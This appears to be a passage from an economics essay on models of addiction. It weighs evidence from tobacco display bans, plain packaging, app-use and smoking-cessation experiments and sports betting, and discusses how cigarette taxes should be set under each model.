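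Bogdanovica, McNeill and Britton (2017), in *Cohort study investigating the effects of first stage of the English tobacco*, followed 1,035 pupils at seven Nottinghamshire schools as the display ban took effect in large shops. The share who said they noticed tobacco displays on most or all supermarket visits changed little, even though supermarkets had covered their displays. The pupils may have been remembering earlier visits or noticing the covered cabinets. Because reported exposure hardly changed, the study can't show much about what happens when exposure ends.

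### Adult smoking and unplanned purchases

The Department of Health and Social Care concluded in 2021 that display bans reduce smoking, and that England's ban had contributed to an important fall in smoking among adults as well as young people. It cited peer-reviewed and commissioned studies, evidence from other countries, falling smoking rates and an increase in attempts to quit. Most people who responded to its consultation thought the ban had failed, although the department noted that they gave no evidence.

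The falling smoking rates are weak evidence that cues matter, because smoking in England had already been declining for about 20 years. An increase in attempts to quit isn't clear evidence either. In the example, a person intends to abstain whenever the harm from a lapse would exceed the 5 she gains from it, however likely she is to lapse. Hiding cigarettes helps her carry out that intention but has little effect on whether she forms it. Growing worry about health would explain the increase at least as well.

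To isolate the effect of the ban, researchers compare the trend in smoking before and after it, a method called interrupted time-series analysis. *Impact on smoking of England's 2012 partial tobacco point of sale display ban* (Kuipers, Beard and colleagues, 2016) applied this method to monthly surveys covering 129,957 adults in total between January 2009 and February 2015, or about 1,750 a month. If the ban cut the share of adults who smoke from 20.0 to 19.6 per cent, the standard error on a simple comparison of the year before with the year after would be about 0.4 percentage points, as large as the effect. Researchers using a survey of this size could easily miss a real effect or mistake a chance fluctuation for one.

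A survey of smoking rates also doesn't record the behaviour the models disagree about. Someone trying to quit who buys one pack on impulse and then resumes her attempt may not change the smoking rate. To test the cue models, researchers would need to ask people before they enter a shop what they mean to buy, then check what they bought, both before and after a ban. The English studies instead measured smoking, awareness or susceptibility.

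The bans also coincided with changes in the information available to smokers. On the day in 2015 that England extended its display ban to small shops, it also limited shops' tobacco price displays to standard lists and small labels. This may have made it harder for smokers to compare brands, which could have changed what they bought even if seeing a pack has no effect on them.

### What a plain pack changes

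British rules require cigarette packs to be a drab dark brown, with the brand name in small standard lettering and no logos. Japan Tobacco, which challenged Australia's plain-packaging law in court, argued that the pack was its "billboard", according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Standardised packaging and pack inserts for tobacco products* (2026), an assessment of the likely effects of new rules. The department also reports that sales of the Lambert & Butler brand rose by £60 million after a special "Celebration" pack appeared in 2004. This shows that packs can sell a brand, but the extra buyers may have switched from other brands without anyone smoking more.

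A plain pack can affect smoking in several ways, and most don't involve cues. *Plain packaging on tobacco products in France*, a study of smokers' attitudes a year after the French law, found that smokers generally think cigarettes from plain packs taste worse. Even the rational smoker in Becker and Murphy's model will cut down if she enjoys each cigarette less. Display bans are therefore a cleaner test of the effect of cues, since they don't change the experience of smoking.

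Plain packs also draw attention to the health warnings. In Australia, the share of smokers who noticed the warning before anything else on the pack doubled, according to *The effects of maximising the UK's tobacco control score on inequalities*, a modelling study. Becker and Murphy's model predicts that a smoker who already knows the risks won't respond, because she learns nothing new from the warning. If she does respond, that fits Bernheim and Rangel's view that thinking about consequences helps people resist. Her response would be evidence that attention matters, but not that the old branding triggered mistakes.

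*Effects of first exposure to plain cigarette packaging on smoking behaviour*, which reports a randomised trial, summarises studies in which researchers asked smokers to use plain packs for several weeks. The smokers felt worse about their packs and about smoking, hid their packs more, and skipped cigarettes more often. Hiding a pack resembles the cue avoidance in Bernheim and Rangel's model, but a smoker might also hide a pack because it is ugly or embarrassing. Participants could also easily guess what the researchers hoped to find.

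In cue models, people learn cues through use, so any effect of removing branding might fade. A smoker who takes every cigarette from a brown pack for several years should come to associate brown packs with smoking, and people who start smoking after the change never learn to respond to the old designs. Display bans avoid this problem because they keep packs of any colour out of sight in shops.

### Smoking after plain packaging

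Australia introduced plain packs in December 2012. The government's later review attributed part of the subsequent fall in smoking to them, while analysts paid by tobacco companies disputed that they had any effect. Both sides had to separate the effect of the packs from the effects of tax rises and of larger health warnings, which were introduced at the same time as the packs. In 2017 a Cochrane review, a systematic survey of the available studies, concluded only that plain packaging "may reduce smoking prevalence". At the time, Australia was the only country whose experience the reviewers could use.

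The expected effects are small. The modelling study assumed that plain packs would reduce the number of smokers by 2 per cent, and it cites experts who predicted about 5 per cent. In 2024, 10.6 per cent of British adults smoked, so a 2 per cent cut would lower the smoking rate by about 0.2 percentage points, and a 5 per cent cut would lower it by about 0.5.

In countries that adopted the law later, smoking was already falling much faster than that. In Norway, where plain packs became compulsory in July 2018, the share of adults who smoked daily fell from 21 to 10 per cent between 2009 and 2018, according to *The Short-term Impact of Standardised Packaging on Smoking and Snus Use*. That is about 1.2 points a year, so a further one-point fall in the year after the law would not show that it worked. The Norwegian rules also covered snus, a moist oral tobacco whose daily use had doubled from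 6 to 12 per cent over the same years. If the law worked on both products, smoking should fall faster and snus use should rise more slowly, which would be more convincing than a change in smoking alone.

Results from England depend on what researchers measure. *Impact of Standardised Packaging of Tobacco Products Regulations on cigarette consumption* found no significant link between plain packs and the number of cigarettes consumed per smoker. This number had been falling until about 2015, then levelled off, apparently before the new packs arrived. The article cites an earlier study that found a sudden fall in the odds of being a smoker.

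Both findings can be true. Suppose 10 of every 100 smokers smoke 5 cigarettes a day and the other 90 smoke 12, an average of 11.3. If 5 of the light smokers quit, the average among the remaining smokers rises to 11.6, although total consumption has fallen. An unchanged average therefore doesn't show that nobody responded. The fall in the odds of smoking also doesn't show why people stopped.

The English packaging rules also introduced a minimum of 20 cigarettes a pack. A smoker who used to buy small packs to limit herself could no longer do so and might smoke more, while one with little cash might buy less often. Researchers could mistake either effect for an effect of plain packaging.

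Plain packaging may also change prices. When all packs look alike, smokers may see less reason to pay for an expensive brand, and the Department of Health and Social Care lists this "downtrading" among the possible costs of its new proposals. If the average price people pay falls by 5 per cent, and each 1 per cent fall raises consumption by 0.4 per cent, consumption rises by 2 per cent. That would cancel the entire effect assumed in the modelling study. Sellers can also raise prices to make up for lost sales, and then part of the apparent effect of plain packs would be a response to price.

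### The law in late 2026

The United Kingdom requires most shops to hide tobacco but doesn't yet require them to hide vapes. A shop may show tobacco to an adult who asks, opening at most 1.5 square metres of shelving in England, Wales and Northern Ireland and 0.1 square metres in Scotland. Specialist tobacconists and duty-free shops have exemptions. Cigarettes and rolling tobacco must come in plain packs, while cigars, pipe tobacco and cigarette papers may still carry colourful branding.

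The Tobacco and Vapes Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, gives ministers the power to go further. *Tobacco and vapes* (2026), a Department of Health and Social Care consultation that opened in July, proposes putting vapes out of sight and in white packs, extending plain brown packaging to all tobacco products, and ending the exemption for duty-free shops. Tobacco would also have to stay hidden when a shopkeeper opened a cabinet to show someone a vape, because seeing it could cause people who have quit, or are trying to, to relapse. This rule assumes that cues matter in much the way Bernheim and Rangel describe.

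Ministers were still considering the responses on packaging and displays on 26 November, according to a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Under-18 Sales Ban Extended To Nicotine Products And All Vapes* (2026). The department had announced other measures on 29 October, in *Under-18 sales ban extended to nicotine products and all vapes* (2026). From that day it was illegal to sell any vape or nicotine product, such as nicotine pouches, to someone under 18 or from a vending machine. From 1 January 2027, shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009.

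Hiding vapes could work against smokers who use them to quit. Western Standard's *Britain hands smokers free vapes*, which relies on a release from a vaping campaign group, reports that the government's regulatory watchdog pointed to this tension and that the department conceded in its assessment that a ban on vape displays could push some people back to smoking. In the cue models, seeing a vape might trigger vaping in a former smoker, but it might also remind her of a less harmful alternative when she wants a cigarette. New Zealand's Ministry of Health (2024) set out the same two aims when it proposed keeping vapes out of sight in places where young people might see them.

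By the British department's count, nine countries require plain packs for all tobacco products: Australia, New Zealand, Ireland, Uruguay, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Canada, Singapore and Belgium. Belgium extended the rule to cigarette papers on 1 June 2026. Denmark and Belgium also require plain packs for herbal smoking products, and Israel and Canada require them for devices that heat tobacco. Canada has required leaflets with advice on quitting inside packs since 2001, and Australia since July 2025. These leaflets make the evidence from packaging harder to interpret, since a smoker who reads one and quits may be responding to the advice rather than the plain pack.

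### How far the laws support the cue models

The evidence so far is compatible with cue-triggered smoking but gives little reason to prefer it to other explanations. A fall in youth smoking after a display ban suggests that the ban worked through advertising and social norms. A fall in adult smoking after plain packaging could be due to cigarettes seeming to taste worse, warnings or price. Finding little or no effect doesn't refute the cue models either, because they concern a minority of shoppers and most of the surveys can't detect small changes.

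England's phased ban offered a better comparison than the national trends. Between 2012 and 2015, supermarkets had to hide cigarettes while corner shops could still display them, and shoppers at both faced the same taxes, warnings and national campaigns. If displays trigger mistakes, people trying to quit should have lapsed less often when they shopped in supermarkets, with no similar change among smokers who meant to buy. Researchers would have to allow for differences between the two shops' customers, for example by following the same people from before the ban, and would need to know who was trying to quit, which sales records don't show.

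## Experiments that measure several mechanisms in the same people

Sales records and national surveys show how much people smoke, but not what they planned, what they expected, or what they would pay to restrict themselves. An experiment can measure all of these in the same people. The table gives each model's predictions for a person who fits only that model.

| Observation | Rational addiction | Naive present bias | Sophisticated present bias | Projection bias | Cue-triggered mistake |
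|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price: does she cut down before a price rise she knows is coming? | yes | yes | yes | less, and not at all if α is 1 | yes, in her planned use |
| Timing: does she choose more on the spot than a day ahead? | no | yes | yes | only if her craving has changed | only if she has met a cue |
| Payment: will she pay to restrict her later use? | no | no | yes | no | yes, for an obstacle but not a fine |
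| Forecast: does she use more than she predicted? | no, on average | yes | no | yes, if she predicts when craving is low | no |
| Cue: does she use less when the cue is absent? | no | no | no | only if the cue causes craving | yes, if she meant to abstain |

The next table shows which observations separate each pair of models.

| | Naive present bias | Sophisticated present bias | Projection bias | Cue-triggered mistake |
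|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational addiction | timing, forecast | timing, payment | price, timing, forecast | timing, payment, cue |
| Naive present bias | | payment, forecast | price, timing | payment, forecast, cue |
| Sophisticated present bias | | | price, payment, forecast | payment (fines), cue |
| Projection bias | | | | price, payment, forecast |

People may fit several models at once. A smoker who pays for a restriction on her smoking and still smokes more than she predicted is partly aware of her present bias, which neither observation alone would show. Economists therefore try to estimate how strong each mechanism is in a group of people.

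### A bonus, a limit and a forecast

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, collected evidence on every row of the first table except the last. In the spring of 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Each participant installed an app that recorded every five seconds which other app was open. They studied the use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 of the 333 minutes the average participant spent on the phone each day.

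The experiment had five three-week periods, the first of which was a baseline. At the start of the second period, Allcott and colleagues told a random quarter of participants that they would receive a bonus for using the six apps less in the third period. The bonus paid $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use, up to $150, which is $2.50 for each hour not spent on the apps. Separately, they gave a random 60 per cent of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps.

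| | Period 2 (bonus announced) | Period 3 (bonus in force) | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the bonus on use of the six apps, minutes a day | −5.1 | −55.9 | −19.2 | −12.3 |

Use was still 19.2 minutes lower in the period after the bonus ended, which is the evidence of habit formation. Allcott and colleagues use Gruber and Köszegi's stock equation, in which a share 1 − d of the stock and current use carries over to the next period. If each unit of stock raises use by r, the 55.9-minute cut during the bonus lowers use in the next period by r(1 − d) × 55.9 minutes. Setting this equal to 19.2 gives r(1 − d) ≈ 0.34.

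The stock is lower in period 5 because use was cut in both period 3 and period 4. The period 4 cut lowers period 5 use by 0.34 × 19.2, or 6.6 minutes, and what remains of the period 3 cut lowers it by (1 − d) × 19.2. These must add up to 12.3 minutes, so 1 − d is about 0.30 and r is about 1.15. A phone habit therefore loses about 70 per cent of its stock in three weeks, although sampling error allows anything from about 50 to 90 per cent.

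The second period tests foresight as the announced cigarette taxes do, but without the problem of hoarding, since screen time can't be stored. The group used 5.1 minutes less, but most of that reduction came soon after the announcement, whereas foresight should produce a larger effect close to the start of the bonus. In the second half of the period the effect was only 2 minutes, compared with the 16.1 that full foresight would produce. Allcott and colleagues conclude that participants took account of only about a tenth of habit formation (α = 0.90, with a plausible range of 0.58 to 1). If they had used the whole period instead of the second half, the response would have been about a third of the predicted one.

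Present bias could explain part of the shortfall. Allcott and colleagues represent self-control problems with a temptation term instead of β. In the moment, a person acts as if an hour on the apps were worth γ dollars more than she thought in advance. This term doesn't change how she responds to a future price, so α accounts for the whole shortfall in their model. A β of 0.7 would reduce the early response to about 70 per cent, as it did for the invented smokers in the earlier example. The response would still be about 11 minutes, far more than the 2 they observed.

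Participants nevertheless knew that the habit would persist. They predicted that the bonus would cut their use by 52 minutes a day while it was in force, and their forecasts for later periods also matched what happened. They hardly acted on these predictions, so "projection bias" here means inattention when choosing, not the misprediction that Loewenstein and colleagues described. From the predictions alone, researchers would have concluded that participants were planners.

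The limits measure self-control problems. Participants had no financial reason to set them, and changes took effect only the next day, so a limit was a choice made in advance. In the last period, 78 per cent of the group still had limits tight enough to have reduced their original use. The tool cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in its first three weeks and by 22 on average over twelve weeks. Since $2.50 an hour had cut use by 55.9 minutes, a charge of about $1.09 an hour would cut it by 24.3 minutes, and this charge is the estimate of γ. The calculation assumes that the limits removed all temptation, but most users could override a limit after a delay of up to 20 minutes, so the true figure may be higher. The alternative estimates range from about $1 to $3.

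Participants without the bonus or the limits also forecast their use, and the gap between forecast and actual use measures naivety. They used the apps for 6.1 minutes a day more than they had predicted, although each survey first reminded them of their recent use and they could earn a small reward for accuracy. The error is 4 per cent of their use. Converted at the same rate, it is worth 27 cents an hour, a quarter of the $1.09. Participants therefore foresaw about three-quarters of their temptation, which explains how they could want limits and still underestimate their use.

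### Weak points in the phone estimates

Allcott and colleagues' best-known estimate is that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of the use of these apps, or 48 minutes a day, which is about twice the measured effect of the limits. In the model, using the apps less today makes them less attractive later, so a cut of 24.3 minutes should grow to 48.

The effect of the limits shrank slightly from 24 minutes in the first three weeks, and was 19 minutes in the final week. With the estimates above, it should have grown to about 41 minutes by the last three weeks. Allcott and colleagues note this conflict and suggest that people lost the motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to prices and to self-control tools. The 16 per cent cut that the limits produced is therefore a safer estimate than 31 per cent.

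Some participants may have set limits because the researchers encouraged them to and guided them through the process in the surveys. Few people use such tools unprompted, and only 5 per cent of those who completed the first survey already had an app to limit their phone use. The experiment excluded these people, although they are the most likely to be sophisticated. Carrera and colleagues found that some people sign up for any contract, but this is less of a worry here because participants kept the limits for weeks, and those who valued them more also reported more addictive behaviour and a stronger wish to cut down. On average, participants gave up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

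The experiment did not remove cues for any group. In Bernheim and Rangel's model, three weeks of lighter use would also have a lasting effect, because it would lower the chance of a cue-triggered lapse. Allcott and colleagues accept that cues could explain the persistence, as could changes in online friendships. An extra group with notifications turned off but apps otherwise working as usual would have provided some evidence on the role of cues.

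The participants' choices are evidence against the strict version of the hot mode, for the same reason that smokers' deposits are. When the participants compared the bonus with a fixed payment, 24 per cent said they wanted an incentive to use their phones less, even if they might earn less money.

### Paying smokers to abstain and asking what the offer is worth

The smoking experiment by Chaloupka, Levy and White also combines incentives with predictions. It ran from March to June 2017, according to its entry in a public trial registry, *Estimating Biased Beliefs in Cigarette Smoking Cessation* (Levy and White 2017). Smokers could earn money each week for not smoking, and saliva tests for cotinine checked whether they had abstained. The researchers also asked participants to predict how they would respond to such payments, and to value payments for abstaining on future dates.

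The valuations show how much trouble with self-control a smoker expects. Suppose she thinks she has a 30 per cent chance of abstaining next week, or 50 per cent if she is paid $20 to do so. If she is time consistent, the offer is worth at least $6 to her, which she could expect to earn without changing her behaviour. It is worth at most $10, her expected earnings with the offer, because when she abstains only for the money she gives up smoking she would have preferred. If her chance of abstaining rises linearly with the payment, the offer is worth $8.

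If she values the offer at $12 instead, the extra $4 is what she would pay for a 20-point higher chance of abstaining. She therefore expects to undervalue a week without cigarettes by $4/0.2, or $20, when the time comes. Everyone can answer a question like this, so the method doesn't depend on who signs a contract, and Carrera and colleagues prefer it for measuring awareness of self-control problems. Allcott and colleagues used it on their phone bonus and found more awareness than the forecasts had suggested.

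If smokers like her predict a 50 per cent chance of abstaining and the saliva tests show that only 35 per cent do, they are too optimistic, but the cause could be naive present bias or projection bias. Asking for predictions about several dates could separate the two causes. A naive smoker overestimates her restraint in every future week. A smoker with projection bias who has just had a cigarette is too optimistic about the first week, when withdrawal is worst, but too pessimistic about a week that follows a month without smoking, when her craving will have faded.

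This design has an advantage over the phone experiment for studying nicotine because its participants are smokers. But its tests are less precise than a phone's record of use. Cotinine leaves the body within days, so a weekly test can miss a cigarette smoked early in the week, and a pass-or-fail result doesn't show whether someone who failed had cut down.

### Sports betting and the case for looking further

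*Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?* (Brown, Grasley and Guido, 2025) applies the approach to gambling, measuring self-control problems and beliefs about winnings among frequent sports bettors. The 444 participants were all high-volume bettors, according to *The Rise of Sports Betting* (2026), a Stanford IFDM policy brief on the study. The average participant expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents for every dollar wagered. None of the five models includes this overoptimism. Brown and colleagues also found significant self-control problems, but judged them smaller than the overoptimism.

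A bettor can overestimate her returns and still keep to her plans. Suppose a $100 bet loses $7.50 on average and its excitement is worth $5 to her. She bets because she believes she will break even, and ends up $2.50 worse off on average. She would make the same choice a day ahead, she forecasts her betting correctly, and she sees no reason to pay for a restriction. Researchers would find the mistake only by comparing the returns she expects with those she gets.

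Experience had evidently not corrected these beliefs, which fits poorly with the idea that people slowly learn what a habit costs them. The sample may partly explain this, because people who overestimate their winnings are more likely to become frequent bettors. Stanford IFDM's *Sports Betting's Rise and Line Between Entertainment and Problem Gambling* reports that bettors especially underestimated their losses on parlays, which combine several bets and pay only if all of them win.

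The closest equivalent to the bettors' error in smoking is a smoker's belief that the health risks don't apply to her. Researchers can't check that belief within a few weeks, as they can with betting losses, so the size of the bettors' error is little guide to the size of smokers' errors. Still, the experiment suggests that studies of smoking and drinking should measure beliefs about harm separately from β. Otherwise researchers could mistake a person's low estimate of the harm for a low β.

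Brookings (2026) published a brief on the phone results in June, three months after the decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta et al.* found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. The evidence in the brief comes from the 2020 experiment, which supports the claim that many adults have trouble limiting their use. But the experiment didn't vary the design of the apps, so it can't show which features are responsible. All the participants were at least 18, so it also provides no direct evidence about children.

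Its estimates apply poorly to cigarettes and alcohol. A smoker in withdrawal may find a 39 per cent cut much harder than a Facebook user does, and her habit stock may decay at a different rate. Smokers also have no tool that caps them at five cigarettes a day and lets them change the cap for the next day, so the popularity of phone limits is a poor guide to how many smokers would accept deposits or medicines. For alcohol, Schilbach's results suggest that drinking itself weakens self-control. If so, a single value of γ would not fit both the first drink and the fourth.

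## Welfare and taxation under each model

A cigarette tax can reduce smoking in all three models, but whether smoking less is good for the smoker depends on the model. Economists usually justify the tax by an externality, the harm that smoking does to other people. Present bias adds an internality, harm that the smoker does to herself and fails to weigh. She also harms herself if cues make her smoke by mistake, but a tax may then be the wrong remedy.

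### Counting only the harm to others

In Becker and Murphy's model, a smoker has already weighed the harm she does to herself, so the government should tax her only for the harm she does to others. *A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads* (Gruber and Koszegi, 2002) reviews estimates of that harm. One study put it at 16 cents a pack in 1986, and the Congressional Research Service's update put it at 37 cents. The estimates are low because smokers leave other people with higher medical bills but also die early, so they draw less from Medicare and Social Security. Kip Viscusi concluded that smoking saves other people money. The average American cigarette tax was 76 cents a pack, which was too high by this reasoning.

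These estimates leave out second-hand smoke, which may cost as much as 70 cents a pack, and the care of underweight babies born to smokers, which may cost 42 to 72 cents. Adding the highest figures to the 37 cents gives about $1.80. But most of this harm falls on the smoker's own family. If she cares about their health as much as her own, she has already taken the harm into account, and it isn't an externality. So even economists who accept rational addiction can disagree about whether the tax should be close to zero or well over a dollar.

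### Adding the harm smokers do to themselves

Gruber and Köszegi calculated the tax that would correct a sophisticated smoker's present bias, ignoring any harm to others. They assumed that shops pass the whole tax on to smokers and that the government returns the revenue to them in a way that doesn't depend on how much they smoke. The tax per pack is

tax = (1 − β)H × [1 − δ(1 − d)(1 + r)] / [1 − δ(1 − d)(1 + (1 − β)r)]

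where H is the total future harm from a pack and r, which they write as λ, is the number of extra cigarettes that each extra unit of stock makes her smoke.

H counts only the harm from early death. If a life is valued at $6.4 million, a year at the end of a smoker's life is worth $99,110. Smokers lose 6.1 years on average, so the harm is $30.45 a pack, which corresponds to smoking about a pack a day for 54 years. With β at 0.9 over a month, a smoker ignores a tenth of the harm, or $3.05. With δ at 1, d at 0.6 and r at 0.7, the numerator of the fraction is 1 − 0.4 × 1.7 = 0.32 and the denominator is 1 − 0.4 × 1.07 = 0.572. The tax is therefore $3.05 × 0.32/0.572, or $1.70.

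A sophisticated smoker already smokes a little less to restrain her later selves, so the tax is lower than the $3.05 she ignores. If her stock had no effect on her smoking (r = 0), she would have no reason to do this, and the tax would be the full $3.05. The table shows how the tax varies with d and r.

| | d = 0.5 | d = 0.6 | d = 0.7 | d = 0.8 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.9 | $0.33 | $1.30 | $1.95 | $2.41 | $2.76 |
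| r = 0.7 | $0.98 | $1.70 | $2.19 | $2.56 | $2.83 |
| r = 0.5 | $1.60 | $2.10 | $2.44 | $2.70 | $2.89 |

The data rule out some of these combinations. In the model, each month's change in smoking after a tax rise is (1 − d)(1 + r) times the previous month's. Gruber and Köszegi found that the change between months 7 and 13 was only 0.126 of the change between months 1 and 7, which implies a monthly ratio of about 0.71. With d at 0.5 and r at 0.9 the ratio would be 0.95, so the lowest tax in the table doesn't fit the data. With a ratio of 0.71, the tax is $1.86 if d is 0.5 and $1.35 if d is 0.7. Gruber and Köszegi took a dollar a pack as a safe lower limit.

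The tax is much more sensitive to β. With d at 0.6 and r at 0.7, a β of 0.7 would raise it from $1.70 to $5.67, and a β of 1 would reduce it to zero. Gruber and Köszegi chose 0.9 as a modest value in light of laboratory experiments, but their own data on smokers could not show whether β was below 1. The tax also depends on the value of a life, for which they used the midpoint of a range from $3 million to $7 million in 1990 dollars. The two ends of that range would give taxes of $1.02 and $2.38. The calculation shows that a small present bias would justify a large tax because smoking does so much harm. It is not evidence that smokers have the bias, and the tax would make a smoker without it worse off.

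A naive smoker needs a higher tax than a sophisticated one, because she also misjudges how much she will smoke later. The best tax for sophisticated smokers never stops all harmful smoking, but the best tax for naive smokers may. Gruber and Köszegi therefore recommend cautious intervention for people who know they have a self-control problem and stricter intervention for people who don't know it.

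They also conclude that if voters won't accept a high enough tax on adults, taxes on the young should be higher than they would otherwise be, because smoking at one age leads to smoking at another. Similarly, they argue that if the government can't stop people smoking at home, it should be stricter in bars and restaurants.

Gruber and Köszegi argue that sophisticated smokers who want to be restrained need a government to do it because markets undermine commitment devices. If one company sold an injection that made smoking painful, another could profit by selling the antidote. A private contract that fines the smoker is also hard to enforce, since it is difficult to prove in court that she smoked. The deposit contracts in the Philippines partly solved this problem with urine tests, but few people signed up.

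Projection bias also justifies a tax, but a different one, because it distorts only a smoker's predictions of her own tastes. She may still weigh the prospect of dying six years early correctly, since that isn't a change in tastes. If so, the tax should cover only the stronger cravings and less enjoyable evenings that she fails to foresee, which are harder to price than deaths.

### Taxing a mistake

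In Bernheim and Rangel's model, a tax changes only what people choose in the cold mode, when they are already making the best choice. It can therefore reduce drug use and still make people worse off. In the earlier example, a $4 price rise led the woman who loses 10 in future value from a lapse to stay in, cutting her lapses from 30 to 5 per cent of evenings. But going out had been the better choice for her despite the risk, because she enjoys it. If the rise is a tax, the value of her evening falls from 8.5 to 7.75, even when the government returns all the money.

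The table compares the tax with a policy that makes the drug unavailable half the time. Each figure is the value of an evening, including future costs. The second person uses the drug on purpose and loses only 3 from each use.

| | No policy | $4 tax, revenue returned | Drug unavailable half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means to abstain (loses 10 from a lapse) | 8.5 | 7.75 | 9.25 |
| Uses on purpose (loses 3 from each use) | 12 | 10.6 | 11 |

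Scarcity helps someone who is trying to abstain because it prevents some lapses without spoiling her evenings out. It harms someone who plans to use the drug, but that person can look for a seller or keep a supply at home, so in practice scarcity should affect unplanned use more. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that banning a drug can be better than leaving it alone. They leave out black markets, corruption and the cost of enforcement, which are most of the case against bans. A ban also raises the drug's price, which is worse than raising it with a tax because the government doesn't get the money.

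A subsidy can be better than a tax in this model. Suppose a woman has $50 to spend on an evening and a dose costs $10. She has $40 left for everything else if she lapses, which happens on 30 per cent of evenings, and $50 if she doesn't. With a $4 tax, the government collects an average of $1.20 an evening from people like her and gives each of them $1.20 back. She then has $37.20 after a lapse and $51.20 otherwise, so the tax takes money from her on the evenings when she is already poorer. With a $4 subsidy, funded by charging each person $1.20 an evening, she has $42.80 and $48.80. Her average is $47 in all three cases, but most people would rather have the money spread evenly, so the subsidy works as insurance against lapses. The argument fails if a person who has taken the drug has much less use for other spending.

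These results assume that nobody in the hot mode responds to price. Suppose the $4 tax helps the first woman resist half of the cues that would have made her lapse. She then goes out as before, lapses on 15 per cent of evenings, and her evening is worth 9.25, so the tax makes her better off. Bernheim and Rangel expect a small tax to be worthwhile if people respond strongly enough when tempted. The Philippine woman's deposit helped her refuse cigarettes in a smoky bar, which suggests that some people do respond, so results that assume no response are a poor guide to cigarette taxes.

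Bernheim and Rangel's preferred policy is to let people ban themselves from buying the drug. Licensed sellers would supply anyone who had not given up the right to buy on that date in advance. This would let people who fear a lapse prevent it, without restricting those who use on purpose. The policy would work less well if people couldn't predict when they would want the drug, and it would fail if they could easily buy from someone else.

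### Whose preferences count

Anyone designing a tax to correct present bias must decide which of the smoker's preferences to respect. Gruber and Köszegi use her long-run preferences, the ones she has when all the consequences are still in the future, because she would use these if she voted today on a tax that began tomorrow.

The obvious objection is that the planner sides with one self against another. The same woman plans not to smoke tomorrow and wants a cigarette tonight, and it isn't clear why her plan should take priority. Glen Whitman's *Against the New Paternalism* (2006), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares the conflict to a dispute between neighbours. The impatient self harms the patient one by smoking, but the patient self also harms the impatient one by stopping her. Whitman adds that people already settle these conflicts themselves, for example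 with promises and small rewards, and know their own circumstances better than a legislature does. But these methods often fail for smokers, since many attempts to quit end in relapse.

Gruber and Köszegi partly avoid the problem of choosing which self's preferences the planner should follow, because every self would accept a small tax. A smoker stops at the point where one more cigarette is barely worth having, so smoking slightly less tonight leaves her almost no worse off. The tax also makes her later selves smoke slightly less, which she wants. This argument supports only a small tax and doesn't show that $1.70 is right.

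Another approach is to let the smoker's self at the time the tax begins choose the rate. She would accept restraint on her future smoking but not on her smoking now, so she would choose a lower tax. The difference is small when she values the future almost as much as the present, because the disagreement concerns only one period.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Bernheim and Rangel proposed a standard that doesn't favour any self. One option is better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. In the earlier drinking example, the woman with a β of 0.7 drinks on the evening itself if the pleasure is worth more than 8.4, but a day ahead she would choose to drink only if it was worth more than 12. Below 8.4 she always abstains and above 12 she always drinks, so the standard ranks the two options. Between 8.4 and 12 her choices conflict and the standard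 doesn't rank the options, but these are the cases for which people want a tax.

The standard can be made more decisive by excluding choices that come from a faulty process. In the cue model, this means ignoring a person's choices in the hot mode and relying on those she makes in the cold mode. The advantage is that a planner needs evidence, such as brain research, that the process failed, and can't call a choice a mistake just because he disapproves of it. However, the dopamine research doesn't show that a particular cigarette was a mistake. Any drug that people would choose in the cold mode is also acceptable under the standard. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that soma, the drug in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* that makes people happy whatever their circumstances, would be beneficial in their model.

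The economist Robert Sugden rejects this approach. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that behavioural economists imagine a rational person trapped inside a faulty psychology, and try to recover that person's "purified" preferences by removing the errors. They say psychology gives no reason to think such a person exists. If someone picks cake when it is at the front of a canteen counter and fruit when fruit is there, perfect reasoning would not tell them which they really prefer. Sugden would judge policies by the opportunities they give people, including the opportunity to act on an impulse.

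The criticism is strong when only the display changes. It is weaker for a smoker who says for years that she wants to stop, pays to be kept from smoking and is glad when she succeeds. Her statements and choices mostly agree, so a planner can take them seriously without inventing an inner person. But they don't show how much she would pay to stop, which the planner needs to know to set a tax.

### Asking smokers whether they are happier

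People's choices can't show which self is right, so some economists have used happiness surveys. A tax rise should make a time-consistent smoker less happy, but it could make a present-biased smoker happier by helping her do what she had planned. Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan compared Americans' self-reported happiness with the cigarette taxes in their states. Gruber and Koszegi report that higher taxes were associated with greater happiness among smokers but not among other people.

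Comparing current smokers before and after a tax rise can mislead, because those who quit drop out of the group. In the published version, *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (2005), Gruber and Mullainathan compared people by how likely they were to smoke, given their other characteristics. They found the same pattern in Canada.

Later studies have reached conflicting results. Leicester and Levell (2016), in *Anti-Smoking Policies and Smoker Well-Being*, followed British people for almost 20 years and found that tobacco tax rises modestly improved the well-being of likely smokers relative to others. Odermatt and Stutzer (2015), in *Smoking Bans, Cigarette Prices and Life Satisfaction*, used surveys from 40 European countries and regions and found that higher prices made likely smokers less satisfied, while bans on smoking in public places made smokers who wanted to quit more satisfied.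 Their results fit the cue model, in which a tax may only cost people money but a ban removes some of the sights and smells that make them lapse.

The surveys would be a poor measure of a tax's benefits even if their results were consistent. They measure how people feel now, when someone who has just quit may be in withdrawal, but most of the health gains come decades later. A tax could therefore make smokers less happy this year and still benefit them greatly over their lifetimes. Evidence that a tax makes smokers happier is harder to reconcile with rational addiction, but because the results conflict, they give present bias only modest support.

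### Who pays

Poor people spend a larger share of their income on cigarettes. In American data for 1997 and 1998, the poorest quarter spent 3.2 per cent of their income on them and the richest quarter 0.4 per cent, according to Gruber and Koszegi. Grouping people by total spending or education, which reflect lifetime income better than a single year's earnings, narrows the gap from eightfold to about fourfold. In the rational addiction model, a cigarette tax therefore takes a larger share of income from the poor.

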